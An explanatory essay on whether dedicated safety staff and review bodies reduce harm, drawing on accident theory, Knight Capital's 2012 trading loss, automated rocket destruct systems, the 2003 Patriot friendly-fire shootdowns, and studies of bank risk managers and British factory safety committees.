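# Dedicated Safety Staff and Review Bodies in Military and Frontier AI Organisations

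## What is dedicated safety staff, and why have it?

Dedicated safety staff are people whose main job is to find, reduce and report risks of harm, and who are not responsible for delivering the product or the mission. Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical firms, space agencies and armed forces employ them, as do some frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of these organisations also have review bodies, which are standing groups that must examine a system or decision before it goes ahead.

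Every manager in these organisations is already responsible for safety. A plant manager whose tank overflows, for example, cannot excuse it by saying that tanks were another department's responsibility. The reason to also employ someone who works only on safety depends partly on the job, because people use "safety staff" loosely for at least four different jobs.

### Four jobs

Before a system runs, a safety engineer reviews its drawings, code and test results with the designers. She asks how each part could contribute to harm, rates the risk, proposes a change and checks that it was made. In *Technology and tactics*, an article on AI in decisions to go to war, Assaad and Williams (2026) describe the traditional aim of safety engineering as minimising harm over a system's whole life, with measures in place before it is allowed to operate.

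Much of a safety engineer's skill lies in spotting hazards that arise from how parts interact. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The landing legs produced spurious signals as they deployed, and the software took these for touchdown and shut the engines off too early. The legs and software both worked as specified, so testing each separately would not have found the fault. A safety engineer can typically decide how to rate such a hazard and what to recommend, but a manager decides whether to accept the risk.

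A unit safety officer works where the system is used, such as in a squadron, on a ship or in a factory. The officer spends the week inspecting work areas, reading near-miss reports, briefing crews and checking that people are trained for their tasks. The officer advises the commander or site manager and can usually halt a plainly dangerous task on the spot, but cannot normally cancel the mission.

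Members of a pre-release review board often have other jobs. They read test results and risk assessments, question the team that wants to proceed, and then approve, refuse or approve with conditions. Assaad and Williams want this kind of review for military AI decision aids. Trained experts would either decide against using the system or specify both the measures that make its use safe and the events that trigger a new review. A board can have formal power to refuse and still approve most of what it reviews. According to Dulac and colleagues, the Space Shuttle had over 3,000 waivers at any given time, each allowing it to fly with a potential problem unresolved. For comparison, it had a little over 4,000 components whose failure could mean loss of the vehicle, though some of these had a backup.

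Incident investigators start work after an accident or near miss. They collect logs, interview people, reconstruct the sequence of events and write recommendations for others to carry out. They aim to prevent a repeat rather than assign blame, which is hard to do. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his own theory, observes that investigations usually blame the operators first. If the operators were at fault, the organisation needs only better operators and can leave everything else unchanged. He adds that investigators blame the conditions they find at the site of an accident, but nobody visits the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

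An organisation can have one of these jobs and lack the rest, or lack all of them, as Uber's self-driving unit lacked a safety division and a safety manager when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. (Internal audit, which tells a company's board whether risk controls work, is a separate function again.)

### Who answers to whom

How much any of these people can change depends on their relationship to line management and on their reporting line. Line management means the managers who are responsible for delivering the product or mission and who also own its risks. At a bus company, this is the depot manager, who must get the buses out at six and is accountable if the brakes fail. A reporting line is the chain of people to whom a post answers and who decide its budget, pay and dismissal. If the depot manager sets the brake inspector's bonus, the inspector's reporting line includes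 the person whose buses she may want to hold back.

Stop authority is the formal power to halt a test, release or operation until a named person overrules the halt. A bus company's inspector has it if she can take a bus out of service by hanging a tag on it, and only the chief engineer may remove the tag. System safety is the engineering practice of identifying hazards during design, rating their risk and removing or controlling them. It can produce, for example, a bus that cannot pull away with its doors open. A safety management system is an organisation's written policy, risk procedures, checks and training for safety, run as one programme. The bus company's system combines limits on drivers' hours, fault reports, monthly brake checks and driver training.

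Organisations can give the authority to stop operations to people who are not safety staff. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported on months aboard US aircraft carriers, where events on deck can move too fast for an appeal up the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has the authority, and the obligation, to suspend flight operations at once under the proper circumstances. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not penalise the sailor for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly for being right. Dulac and colleagues point out that this authority is limited, because junior crew can abort a landing under fairly simple conditions but cannot order anything riskier.

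### The case for and the case against

The most obvious argument for dedicated staff is that they have protected time for safety work. A manager with both a deadline and a safety task will tend to put the deadline first. In Dulac and colleagues' model of the causes of the Columbia shuttle disaster, budget cuts and launch pressure lowered the priority of safety work, so less of it got done. Because accidents take time to happen, the cuts looked harmless and encouraged further cuts. The model is a reconstruction and not a measurement, but a similar delay is plausible well beyond NASA.

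Dedicated safety staff are also useful because people whose careers do not depend on meeting delivery targets are better placed to object to an unsafe schedule. Before the Columbia accident, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a space station construction launch, while management maintained that safety came first. Rochlin and colleagues admired the Navy, but still called it a "can-do" organisation that was visibly reluctant to admit that it was not ready. When one carrier's preparation time was cut by two weeks to save money, the crew coped, but at visibly higher risk to people and equipment.

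Specialist skill matters because hazard analysis takes practice to learn, and because the dangerous interaction may lie between two teams' work, as with the Mars lander. Institutional memory matters because staff leave and failures recur. Three of the four failures that combined in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had happened before, according to Perrow. Aircraft carriers replace almost their whole crew about every forty months. Long-serving petty officers pass on the lessons of past failures, as do written procedures that Rochlin and colleagues describe as a "book of historical errors". Those petty officers also run the work, so the carriers show that an organisation needs to retain such lessons, but not that safety staff must be the ones to do it.

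Perrow also tells of a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by trading currencies than by judging risks. It enlarged the trading staff and cut its property inspectors, and the remaining inspectors, short of time, signed up overly risky properties. Losses rose, but the trading gains more than covered them, so the company had no reason to reverse course, and the public suffered the extra fires and explosions. This is an anecdote about an unnamed firm, without figures, but it is closely relevant because it describes what happened when an organisation cut the staff whose job was to look for danger.

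The main worry about dedicated safety staff is that managers will treat safety as the safety office's job and stop taking responsibility for it themselves. Reason (1997) argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* that most of the effective remedies for human error are in the hands of technical managers and regulators, because the remedies concern the conditions under which people work. He was contrasting managers with psychologists, not with safety staff, but his reasoning also applies here, since a safety officer who controls neither the schedule nor the staffing can only ask others to change them.

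Another drawback is paperwork, which can mislead people as well as waste time. Perrow cites the sociologist Lee Clarke on "fantasy documents", such as plans to evacuate Long Island after a reactor meltdown. These documents rest on unrealistic assumptions and extrapolations from minor incidents, yet regulators and the public accept the risky activity because of them. A safety department that mainly produces such documents makes its organisation look safer than it is.

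Safety work also causes delays, which set back the mission and threaten the position of the safety staff. In the Columbia model, more safety work led to more launch delays, which became a reason to give safety work lower priority. Dulac and colleagues suggest protecting it from outside the organisation, for instance with externally enforced standards that schedule and budget pressures cannot weaken.

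Writers on safe organisations disagree about how important a separate safety post is. The blog essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that the organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe do not highlight the idea of an empowered safety executive outside production and business management in their five maxims for reliability, though other writers give it high priority.

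### Two theories of accidents

Behind the dispute lies a larger one, over whether organisations can run very dangerous systems safely at all.

Perrow developed his answer, known as normal accident theory, from the accident at Three Mile Island. The theory is based on two properties of systems, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps must follow in a fixed order without delay, and a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can retract a bad decision, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow argued that small failures there will sooner or later combine to defeat the safeguards. At Three Mile Island, the staff could easily have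 handled any of the four failures alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

Adding safeguards does not solve this, because each one adds complexity. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (first published in 1984) cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. Dulac and colleagues describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. Perrow recommended abandoning the most dangerous systems, shrinking them sharply, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

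On Perrow's account, safety staff have plenty to do, even in the systems he thinks nobody should build. He writes that normal accidents are rare and vastly outnumbered by ordinary component failures, which people could prevent. He counts Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as preventable, but the sorting is not obvious even to specialists, since Rochlin and colleagues had earlier listed Bhopal and Chernobyl as meeting his criteria for a normal accident. Readers often take his theory to mean that safety staff are futile. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US government summary for health workers, goes further than Perrow does and states that a major accident becomes more probable over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety".

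The rival view began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, when Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin started the work, according to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Weick soon joined them. They studied an electricity grid, air traffic control and aircraft carriers because these ought to fail often and do not. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 arrested landings on the USS Enterprise. These took about a million separate settings of the gear that catches the aircraft, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. The researchers credited constant cross-checking (as many as a dozen people may be listening to the same exchange), continual training, and backups for people as well as for machines.

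Dulac and colleagues agree that aircraft carriers have a strong safety culture, but argue that this doesn't refute Perrow's theory. The Berkeley team observed carriers in peacetime, when aircraft can wait or divert, and air traffic control is safe because its designers kept its parts separate. Both systems are loosely coupled, so their good safety records are consistent with Perrow's theory. Dulac and colleagues also say that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate compared with other dangerous work, but they give no figure.

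A fairer test needed a complex, tightly coupled system with many backups, run by disciplined, well-trained people. The political scientist Scott Sagan chose US nuclear weapons. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched formerly classified archives for accidents and close calls and asked which theory better explained each one. The table compares the two positions with his findings, taken from his conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, and Perrow's summary of the book.

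| Issue | High-reliability researchers | Perrow | Sagan's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | Independent channels make the whole more reliable | Extra safeguards add complexity | Extra safety devices often created hidden failures with a common cause |
| Learning | Organisations learn from accidents and near misses | Inquiries tend to blame operators | Group interests limited learning, and some lessons did harm |
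| Priority of safety | Leaders put it first and say so consistently | Trying harder is not enough | It lost out to group interests, production pressure and "macho" values |

Perrow reports that high-reliability theory fared worse, though he is not a neutral judge. The evidence is also hard to interpret because no accidental nuclear war has happened. Defenders of the high-reliability view can say that the last safeguard held every time, while critics can attribute the outcome to luck. The learning row seems the hardest for defenders to explain. Some of the near-accidents were unknown, at least to outsiders, until Sagan uncovered them, and it is difficult to learn from an event when the organisation responsible has an interest in keeping it quiet.

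That finding bears on dedicated staff more directly than either theory does. Skill and protected time do not help much if the people who find a problem belong to the group that would rather not hear of it, so the reporting line seems to be the important variable. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when engineers can also eliminate a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. If they are right, a safety engineer who arrives early can change the properties that worry Perrow, while a safety officer who arrives once the system is running mostly has to work within them.

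Perrow offered no clear solution for systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, where someone can see the whole system, but complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the fault, because only they can make sense of it. Aircraft carriers handle this by letting anyone on deck halt a landing, which works because halting is usually safe, as the aircraft can go round again or fly elsewhere. Giving the nearest person the power to stop helps much less where stopping is itself dangerous, or where the harm is done before anyone notices a problem.

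## What can safety staff do when a system acts faster than people?

Many automated systems act too fast for people to stop them, whereas an aircraft carrier's crew usually has time to halt a landing. By the time a person notices a fault, the system may have acted thousands of times or taken one action that nobody can undo. With such systems, safety staff do most of their useful work before the system runs, by setting limits that it applies automatically, and afterwards, by finding out what went wrong and changing those limits.

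### Counting the actions before a halt

A simple formula gives the effect of speed:

actions taken before a halt = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a system takes 50 actions a second. Its operator needs 12 seconds to notice a fault, 6 to decide to halt the system and 2 to halt it. In those 20 seconds, the system takes 50 × 20 = 1,000 actions. The table compares some ways to reduce that number.

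| Change | Calculation | Actions before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 × 20 | 1,000 |
| The operator responds in half the time | 50 × 10 | 500 |
| Designers limit the system to 5 actions a second | 5 × 20 | 100 |
| An automatic check halts the system within half a second | 50 × 0.5 | 25 |

Practice and better displays can shorten an operator's response time, but are unlikely to bring it down to half a second. Design changes achieve larger reductions but have drawbacks. The slower system does only a tenth of the work, even when nothing is wrong. The automatic check catches only faults that somebody defined beforehand, and it may sometimes halt a healthy system.

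The formula assumes a steady rate and gives every action equal weight. When many copies of a system run together, the rate is their combined rate. This matters for AI agents acting at scale, as they did in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. With a missile launcher, even one action may be too many, so the operator has to respond before the first launch.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

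On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described what happened in a 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

For each customer order, Knight's software sent out one or more smaller orders until it had bought or sold enough shares. An old part of the code, called Power Peg, used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, and in 2005 moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the old code. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers.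 Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

When trading began, 212 customer orders triggered the old code on the eighth server. The code no longer had a working counter, so it sent out smaller orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and it eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

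The average rate was roughly 1,500 trades a second. A 20-second response would have let through about 30,000 trades, less than 1% of the actual total. No one could have prevented the first few thousand by hand. People had ample time to prevent most of the rest, but every part of the response was slow.

Knight's staff could have noticed signs of the problem before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the order software and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before trading started at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building in one account, but their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy.

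Knight's staff took even longer to decide what to do, because the firm had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to diagnose the fault while the software kept trading. When they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, those servers began running Power Peg too.

An automatic limit would have made much of this unnecessary. The account where the trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The firm knew how to build such a connection, since some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

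Knight's compliance department and a separate supervisory control group reviewed its controls several times in the year before the accident. The first review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. None of the reviews examined what would happen if the order software itself malfunctioned, and the later ones did not cover whether Knight needed controls on installing code or on old code left on servers. A senior member of the business unit under review had to approve the control group's work, though the SEC did not list this among the failings.

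Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the August accident. The SEC had the benefit of hindsight, but staff could have compared the code on the eight servers with little effort and without foreseeing how the old code would behave.

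### Limits that apply before an order leaves

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), usually called the market access rule, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. It took effect in stages from July 2011.

The rule requires automatic checks before an order enters the market. They must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or that duplicate earlier ones by mistake. SEC staff guidance adds that the broker must restrict its trading systems to authorised people and send surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade.

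The broker must keep these controls under its own "direct and exclusive control". In narrow cases, it may hand some of them to another registered broker that is better placed to apply them. Customers often send orders through a broker using their own software. If they also controlled the limits, a customer in trouble could raise them just when they were needed.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In its certificate for 2012, Knight stated only that it had "processes" to comply, and the chief executive signed it without noticing the error.

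Knight therefore had a rule, reviews and a signed certificate, but lacked the one control that would have cut the loss. It agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Some firms still fall short. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, lists in *Market Access Rule* brokers that let an exchange or trading venue set their financial limits and others that cannot document what their annual review covered.

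An annual review would be more useful if safety staff flooded the system with faulty orders in a test environment and checked whether the limits stopped them. Staff don't need to act quickly to run this test, or predict which fault will cause a real flood.

### Range safety officers and the computer on the rocket

In rocket launches, people have deliberately handed an emergency decision to a machine. Until 2017, according to DSIAC (2017), a US defence information centre, a range safety officer on the ground gave any command to destroy a rocket launched from Cape Canaveral. On commercial flights, the officer belonged to the military range, not to the company that wanted its rocket to reach orbit. Few safety staff have had such strong stop authority.

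Vandenberg Space Force Base's *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration* describes how the officer compared the rocket's path with the planned one and with zones it had to avoid. If the rocket broke the rules, the officer sent a command that dispersed its propellants, so it lost thrust and the debris fell inside a controlled area.

An autonomous flight safety system now does this on many launches. A computer on the rocket works out the rocket's position from satellite navigation and other sensor data, and applies rules that people wrote before the flight. The system first flew on several launches in "shadow" mode, as a backup to the existing one. According to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*, it took over as the main system on 19 February 2017, on a SpaceX Falcon 9.

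Officials justified the change largely by lower costs and more frequent launches, so human reaction time was probably not the main reason. A commander quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* estimated that a launch needs some 16 range systems if the destruct command is sent from the ground, but about five with the autonomous system.

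The officer does not stay on as a backup. In Vandenberg Space Force Base's *New automated system ensures launch safety*, the wing's chief of safety explained that the ground transmitters cannot destroy the rocket on these launches. He said the level of safety was the same but gave no failure figures. Without an override, any error in the rules or the software must be found before launch.

Much of the safety work therefore happens before launch. People decide where the protected zones lie and how far a rocket may stray before the computer destroys it. They test the software and certify that the version on the rocket has the right rules for that flight. Shadow mode is a good test of whether the system would destroy a healthy rocket. It is a weaker test of whether the system would destroy a failing one, because most rockets do not fail, so testers also need simulated failures.

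Rocket safety suits automation unusually well because specialists can mark the danger as boundaries on a map, and destroying an uncrewed rocket that crosses one is nearly always the safer choice. Air defence has neither advantage, and firing may kill friendly aircrew while holding fire may let a missile through.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and interceptor missiles to shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the shot, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator intervenes.

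During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot took it for an enemy system and fired on it, injuring nobody. About a week later, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

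The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or casualties. But coalition aircraft also made about 41,000 flights in the same airspace, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Some 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate could lead to deaths. If a system misclassifies one friendly observation in a million, for instance, three million observations will produce about three errors.

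The board found that the operating method was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should reply to, also performed very poorly.

The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's IFF had failed, although FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it seemed to the aircrew to be working normally. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. But the British inquiry found faults in those procedures. Caplin (2004), reporting its findings to Parliament as a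 defence minister, listed overly wide criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile and rules of engagement too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry cited in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software and military accidents. That is long compared with the intervals at Knight Capital, but they had little information they could use to contradict the computer.

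After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to add a human check. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone readied them. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, so the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

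The new check had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, and the officer who gave the order either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A safety engineer could have found the problem by running the new procedure in a simulator, if the unit had had access to one and time to use it.

A complete halt also had drawbacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot shot. Hawley notes that authorisation often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. The order therefore effectively took Patriot out of use, though fortunately no more missiles came.

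### Which errors could staff have caught?

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be in the way. Early studies found the mode too unreliable in ambiguous situations, and the Army at first told units not to use it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 changed the Army's mind. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but he failed to persuade the developers of the system and its training. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened in that paper.

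That story comes from Hawley, who is likely to remember his own correct warning favourably, but other evidence supports his main point. The Defense Science Board wrote that the IFF failures had appeared in many training exercises, and that it was puzzled why nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Ding reports that operational testing had also revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct the fault or include it in operator training.

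The false missile track was harder to foresee. It could arise when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, an interaction that Ding thinks developers would have struggled to discover. This is the kind of accident Perrow's theory predicts. But staff did not need to foresee the exact cause to ask what Patriot would do with a false track in automatic mode. Hawley similarly writes that specialists in human performance are good at predicting the kinds of error a system will produce, but poor at predicting when and how often.

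Competent staff could have found most of these errors, and people had found several of them. Finding them earlier would have helped only if someone also had the power to delay or change the system. Ding gives a starker example from 1991, when a timing fault in the Patriot missile defence software let a Scud hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. Specialists knew that the fault worsened the longer the computer ran, and they had written a fix. They gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

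Ding attributes such failures to the way the US military buys software. Contractors settle the requirements before they design and build the system, and operators try it only near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. He cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage. A weapon safety board that first saw the design just before fielding would have few options left, even if it had the power to refuse approval.

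Staff can also raise a problem during design and be overruled. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, worked on Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defence system. He pressed his managers to display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. They left the indicator out for reasonable causes, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading operators. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes reported that a climbing Iranian airliner was descending, and shot it down, killing 290 people. Nobody can know whether the indicator would have prevented this, because the crew may have been reading data from another aircraft.

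Ding's positive example is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that develops its programs with constant feedback from users. When its planning tool faltered during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the team made several fixes within 12 hours. The example is encouraging but a weak guide to weapons, because people have time to repair a planning tool that fails for a few hours.

Experts also disagree about how much to ask of the operators. The Defense Science Board wanted them to have more control over Patriot's decisions. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had. An Army general described the job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley favours longer and harder training, but he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system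 reliably.

The Army changed its training after 2003 and accepted that the system could be wrong. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

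## Do organisations with safety staff have fewer accidents?

Individual accidents are a poor guide to whether safety staff reduce harm, because investigators seldom examine organisations that had no accident. Knight Capital had a compliance department when it had its accident in 2012, but other brokers presumably had similar departments and no accident that year. A better test is to compare many organisations and see whether those with stronger safety functions suffer less harm.

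Researchers have studied this question in banks and factories, and their results weakly suggest that the answer is yes. The most relevant study, on banks, cannot fully separate the effect of good risk managers from that of a cautious employer. Another team repeated the best-known research on factories and did not get the same result. The strongest evidence comes from random inspections in California, but it concerns government inspectors, not an organisation's own staff.

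### Why simple comparisons mislead

Organisations with more accidents may be more likely to hire safety staff, which can make the staff appear to cause accidents. Suppose that ten dangerous factories have 20 injuries a year each and ten safer factories have 5 each. Every dangerous factory hires a safety officer, who cuts its injuries by a quarter, and the safer factories hire none. The factories with officers now have 15 injuries a year each, three times as many as the others. A researcher who compared only the two groups' current injuries would conclude that safety officers triple the number of injuries, although each officer prevents five a year. This is an example of reverse causation, because the injuries led the factories to hire the officers.

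Selection bias can also make safety staff look more effective than they are. Careful managers may hire a safety officer, but they may also buy better machines, train people for longer and turn down risky work. The factory's low injury rate is then partly due to the managers' caution, but researchers cannot easily measure that caution and may attribute its effect to the officer.

Comparing one organisation before and after it hires a safety officer avoids some of this, but can be misleading if the hire follows an unusually bad year. A site that averages four accidents a year will have eight or more in about one year in twenty by chance alone. If its managers hire a safety officer after such a year, accidents will probably fall back towards four whatever the officer does.

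Part of the job of safety staff is to persuade people to report injuries, so recorded injuries can rise while actual injuries fall. Deaths and wrecked aircraft are harder to leave out of the records, but they are much rarer.

No government or company seems to have assigned safety staff at random, so studies of safety staff rely on adjusting for measurable differences between organisations, such as size and industry. Random assignment would also deal with differences that researchers can't measure, such as how careful managers are, because careful managers would be no more likely than others to be given safety staff.

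### Risk managers and the financial crisis

A bank's risk managers do a similar job to safety engineers, but the harm they try to prevent is financial. They estimate how much the bank could lose and object when traders or executives take on too much risk. Those traders and executives often earn bonuses from taking the risks.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. Together these held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. The authors went through company filings by hand and built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was in each year. It combines six facts:

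- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that officer was an executive officer
- whether that officer was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

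Their main measure of harm was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the typical bank, this was 4.7%.

Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) They also had fewer bad loans and much higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these effects, because they compared different banks in two exceptional years and could not adjust for hidden differences between them.

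They therefore also followed the banks from 1995 to 2010. When they compared different banks, a score one standard deviation higher on the index was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the figure was 13.2%. A 13.2% reduction would lower the loss on a typical bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%, which is useful but not enough to save a bank that depended entirely on house prices.

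The risk managers' own contribution to this is less clear. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all had one by 2008. The crisis results therefore provide little evidence on whether having the post helps. They mostly compare banks by how much standing their risk officers had and how attentive their boards were.

Ellul and Yerramilli also split the index into two parts. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans went mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits went mainly with a better-paid risk officer. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither part had a statistically significant link with tail risk. The pay figures are also rough, because companies had to disclose pay only for their top five executives, and the risk officer was among them in about a fifth of cases. For the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just below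 the fifth-highest.

The mechanism is also uncertain. In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with strong risk management had held fewer private-label mortgage-backed securities, which are bundles of home loans not guaranteed by a government-sponsored company. Those securities were central to the crisis, so holding fewer of them would have explained the results. But in the later version, the link was no longer statistically significant after the analysis adjusted for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

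Selection is the main worry, so the study examined what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks chose their risk management rationally, those with the worst losses should have strengthened it most. They did not, and they had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade. This suggests that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk that leads to both bigger losses and weaker risk managers.

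Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any permanent culture, and the link with tail risk remained. But this comparison does not rule out that a bank became more cautious, then both cut its risks and promoted its risk officer. To address this, the study used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the index but should affect the bank's losses in no other way. The variable was the change in the index at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000. Those banks do not know the bank's private plans, so a change in its caution should not affect their hiring.

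The link held in this test too. However, banks of similar size may share lines of business as well as staffing habits, so the instrument may also be related to losses through the type of business. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result, which seems fair. Their study is good evidence against the cynical view that banks appoint risk managers only to satisfy regulators and then ignore them, but weaker evidence about how much difference a risk manager makes.

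### Safety committees in British factories

In a joint safety committee, managers and workers' representatives meet to discuss hazards and injuries. Most members have other jobs, so the committees are more like review bodies than dedicated safety staff. This section covers them because governments relied on a striking statistic about them.

Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, used a 1990 survey of British workplaces to sort 432 private manufacturing sites into eight types by how they handled safety. They adjusted for size, industry, region and workforce make-up. They estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where managers handled safety without consulting workers, and 5.7 fewer per 1,000 where there was a safety committee and unions chose all its employee members.

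British safety regulators turned this into the claim that workplaces with union safety representatives and joint committees had over 50% fewer injuries. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, cites the research as evidence in *The Union Effect*. But even at face value, the research only partly supports the unions' case. Workplaces whose committees had no union-chosen members had an estimated 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000, almost as large a difference as for those with union-chosen members.

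Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to reproduce the result using the same survey. They followed the original method as closely as the published description allowed, then tried simpler versions of it and a later (1998) survey. The table gives the estimates in injuries per 1,000 employees.

| Analysis | Managers alone | With consultation | Statistically significant? |
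|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly and colleagues, 1990 survey, committee chosen by unions | 10.6 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Nichols and colleagues, same survey and type of committee | 5.1 | 4.5 | No |
| Nichols and colleagues, 1990 survey, any form of consultation | 3.4 | 2.9 | Just missed |
| Nichols and colleagues, 1998 survey, any form of consultation | 16.3 | 15.6 | No |
| Nichols and colleagues, 1998 survey, adjusted for reverse causation | 36 | 26 | Yes |

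The 1998 rates are higher partly because that survey used a broader definition of injury, so the differences within each row are more informative than those between rows. The large original difference almost disappears in the second row.

Nichols and colleagues blame the number of variables. The original analysis had 42 for only 432 workplaces, so some categories contained very few sites, and one industry had only four. Moving a few workplaces from one category to another can change the results of such a model, and the two teams inevitably classified some workplaces differently.

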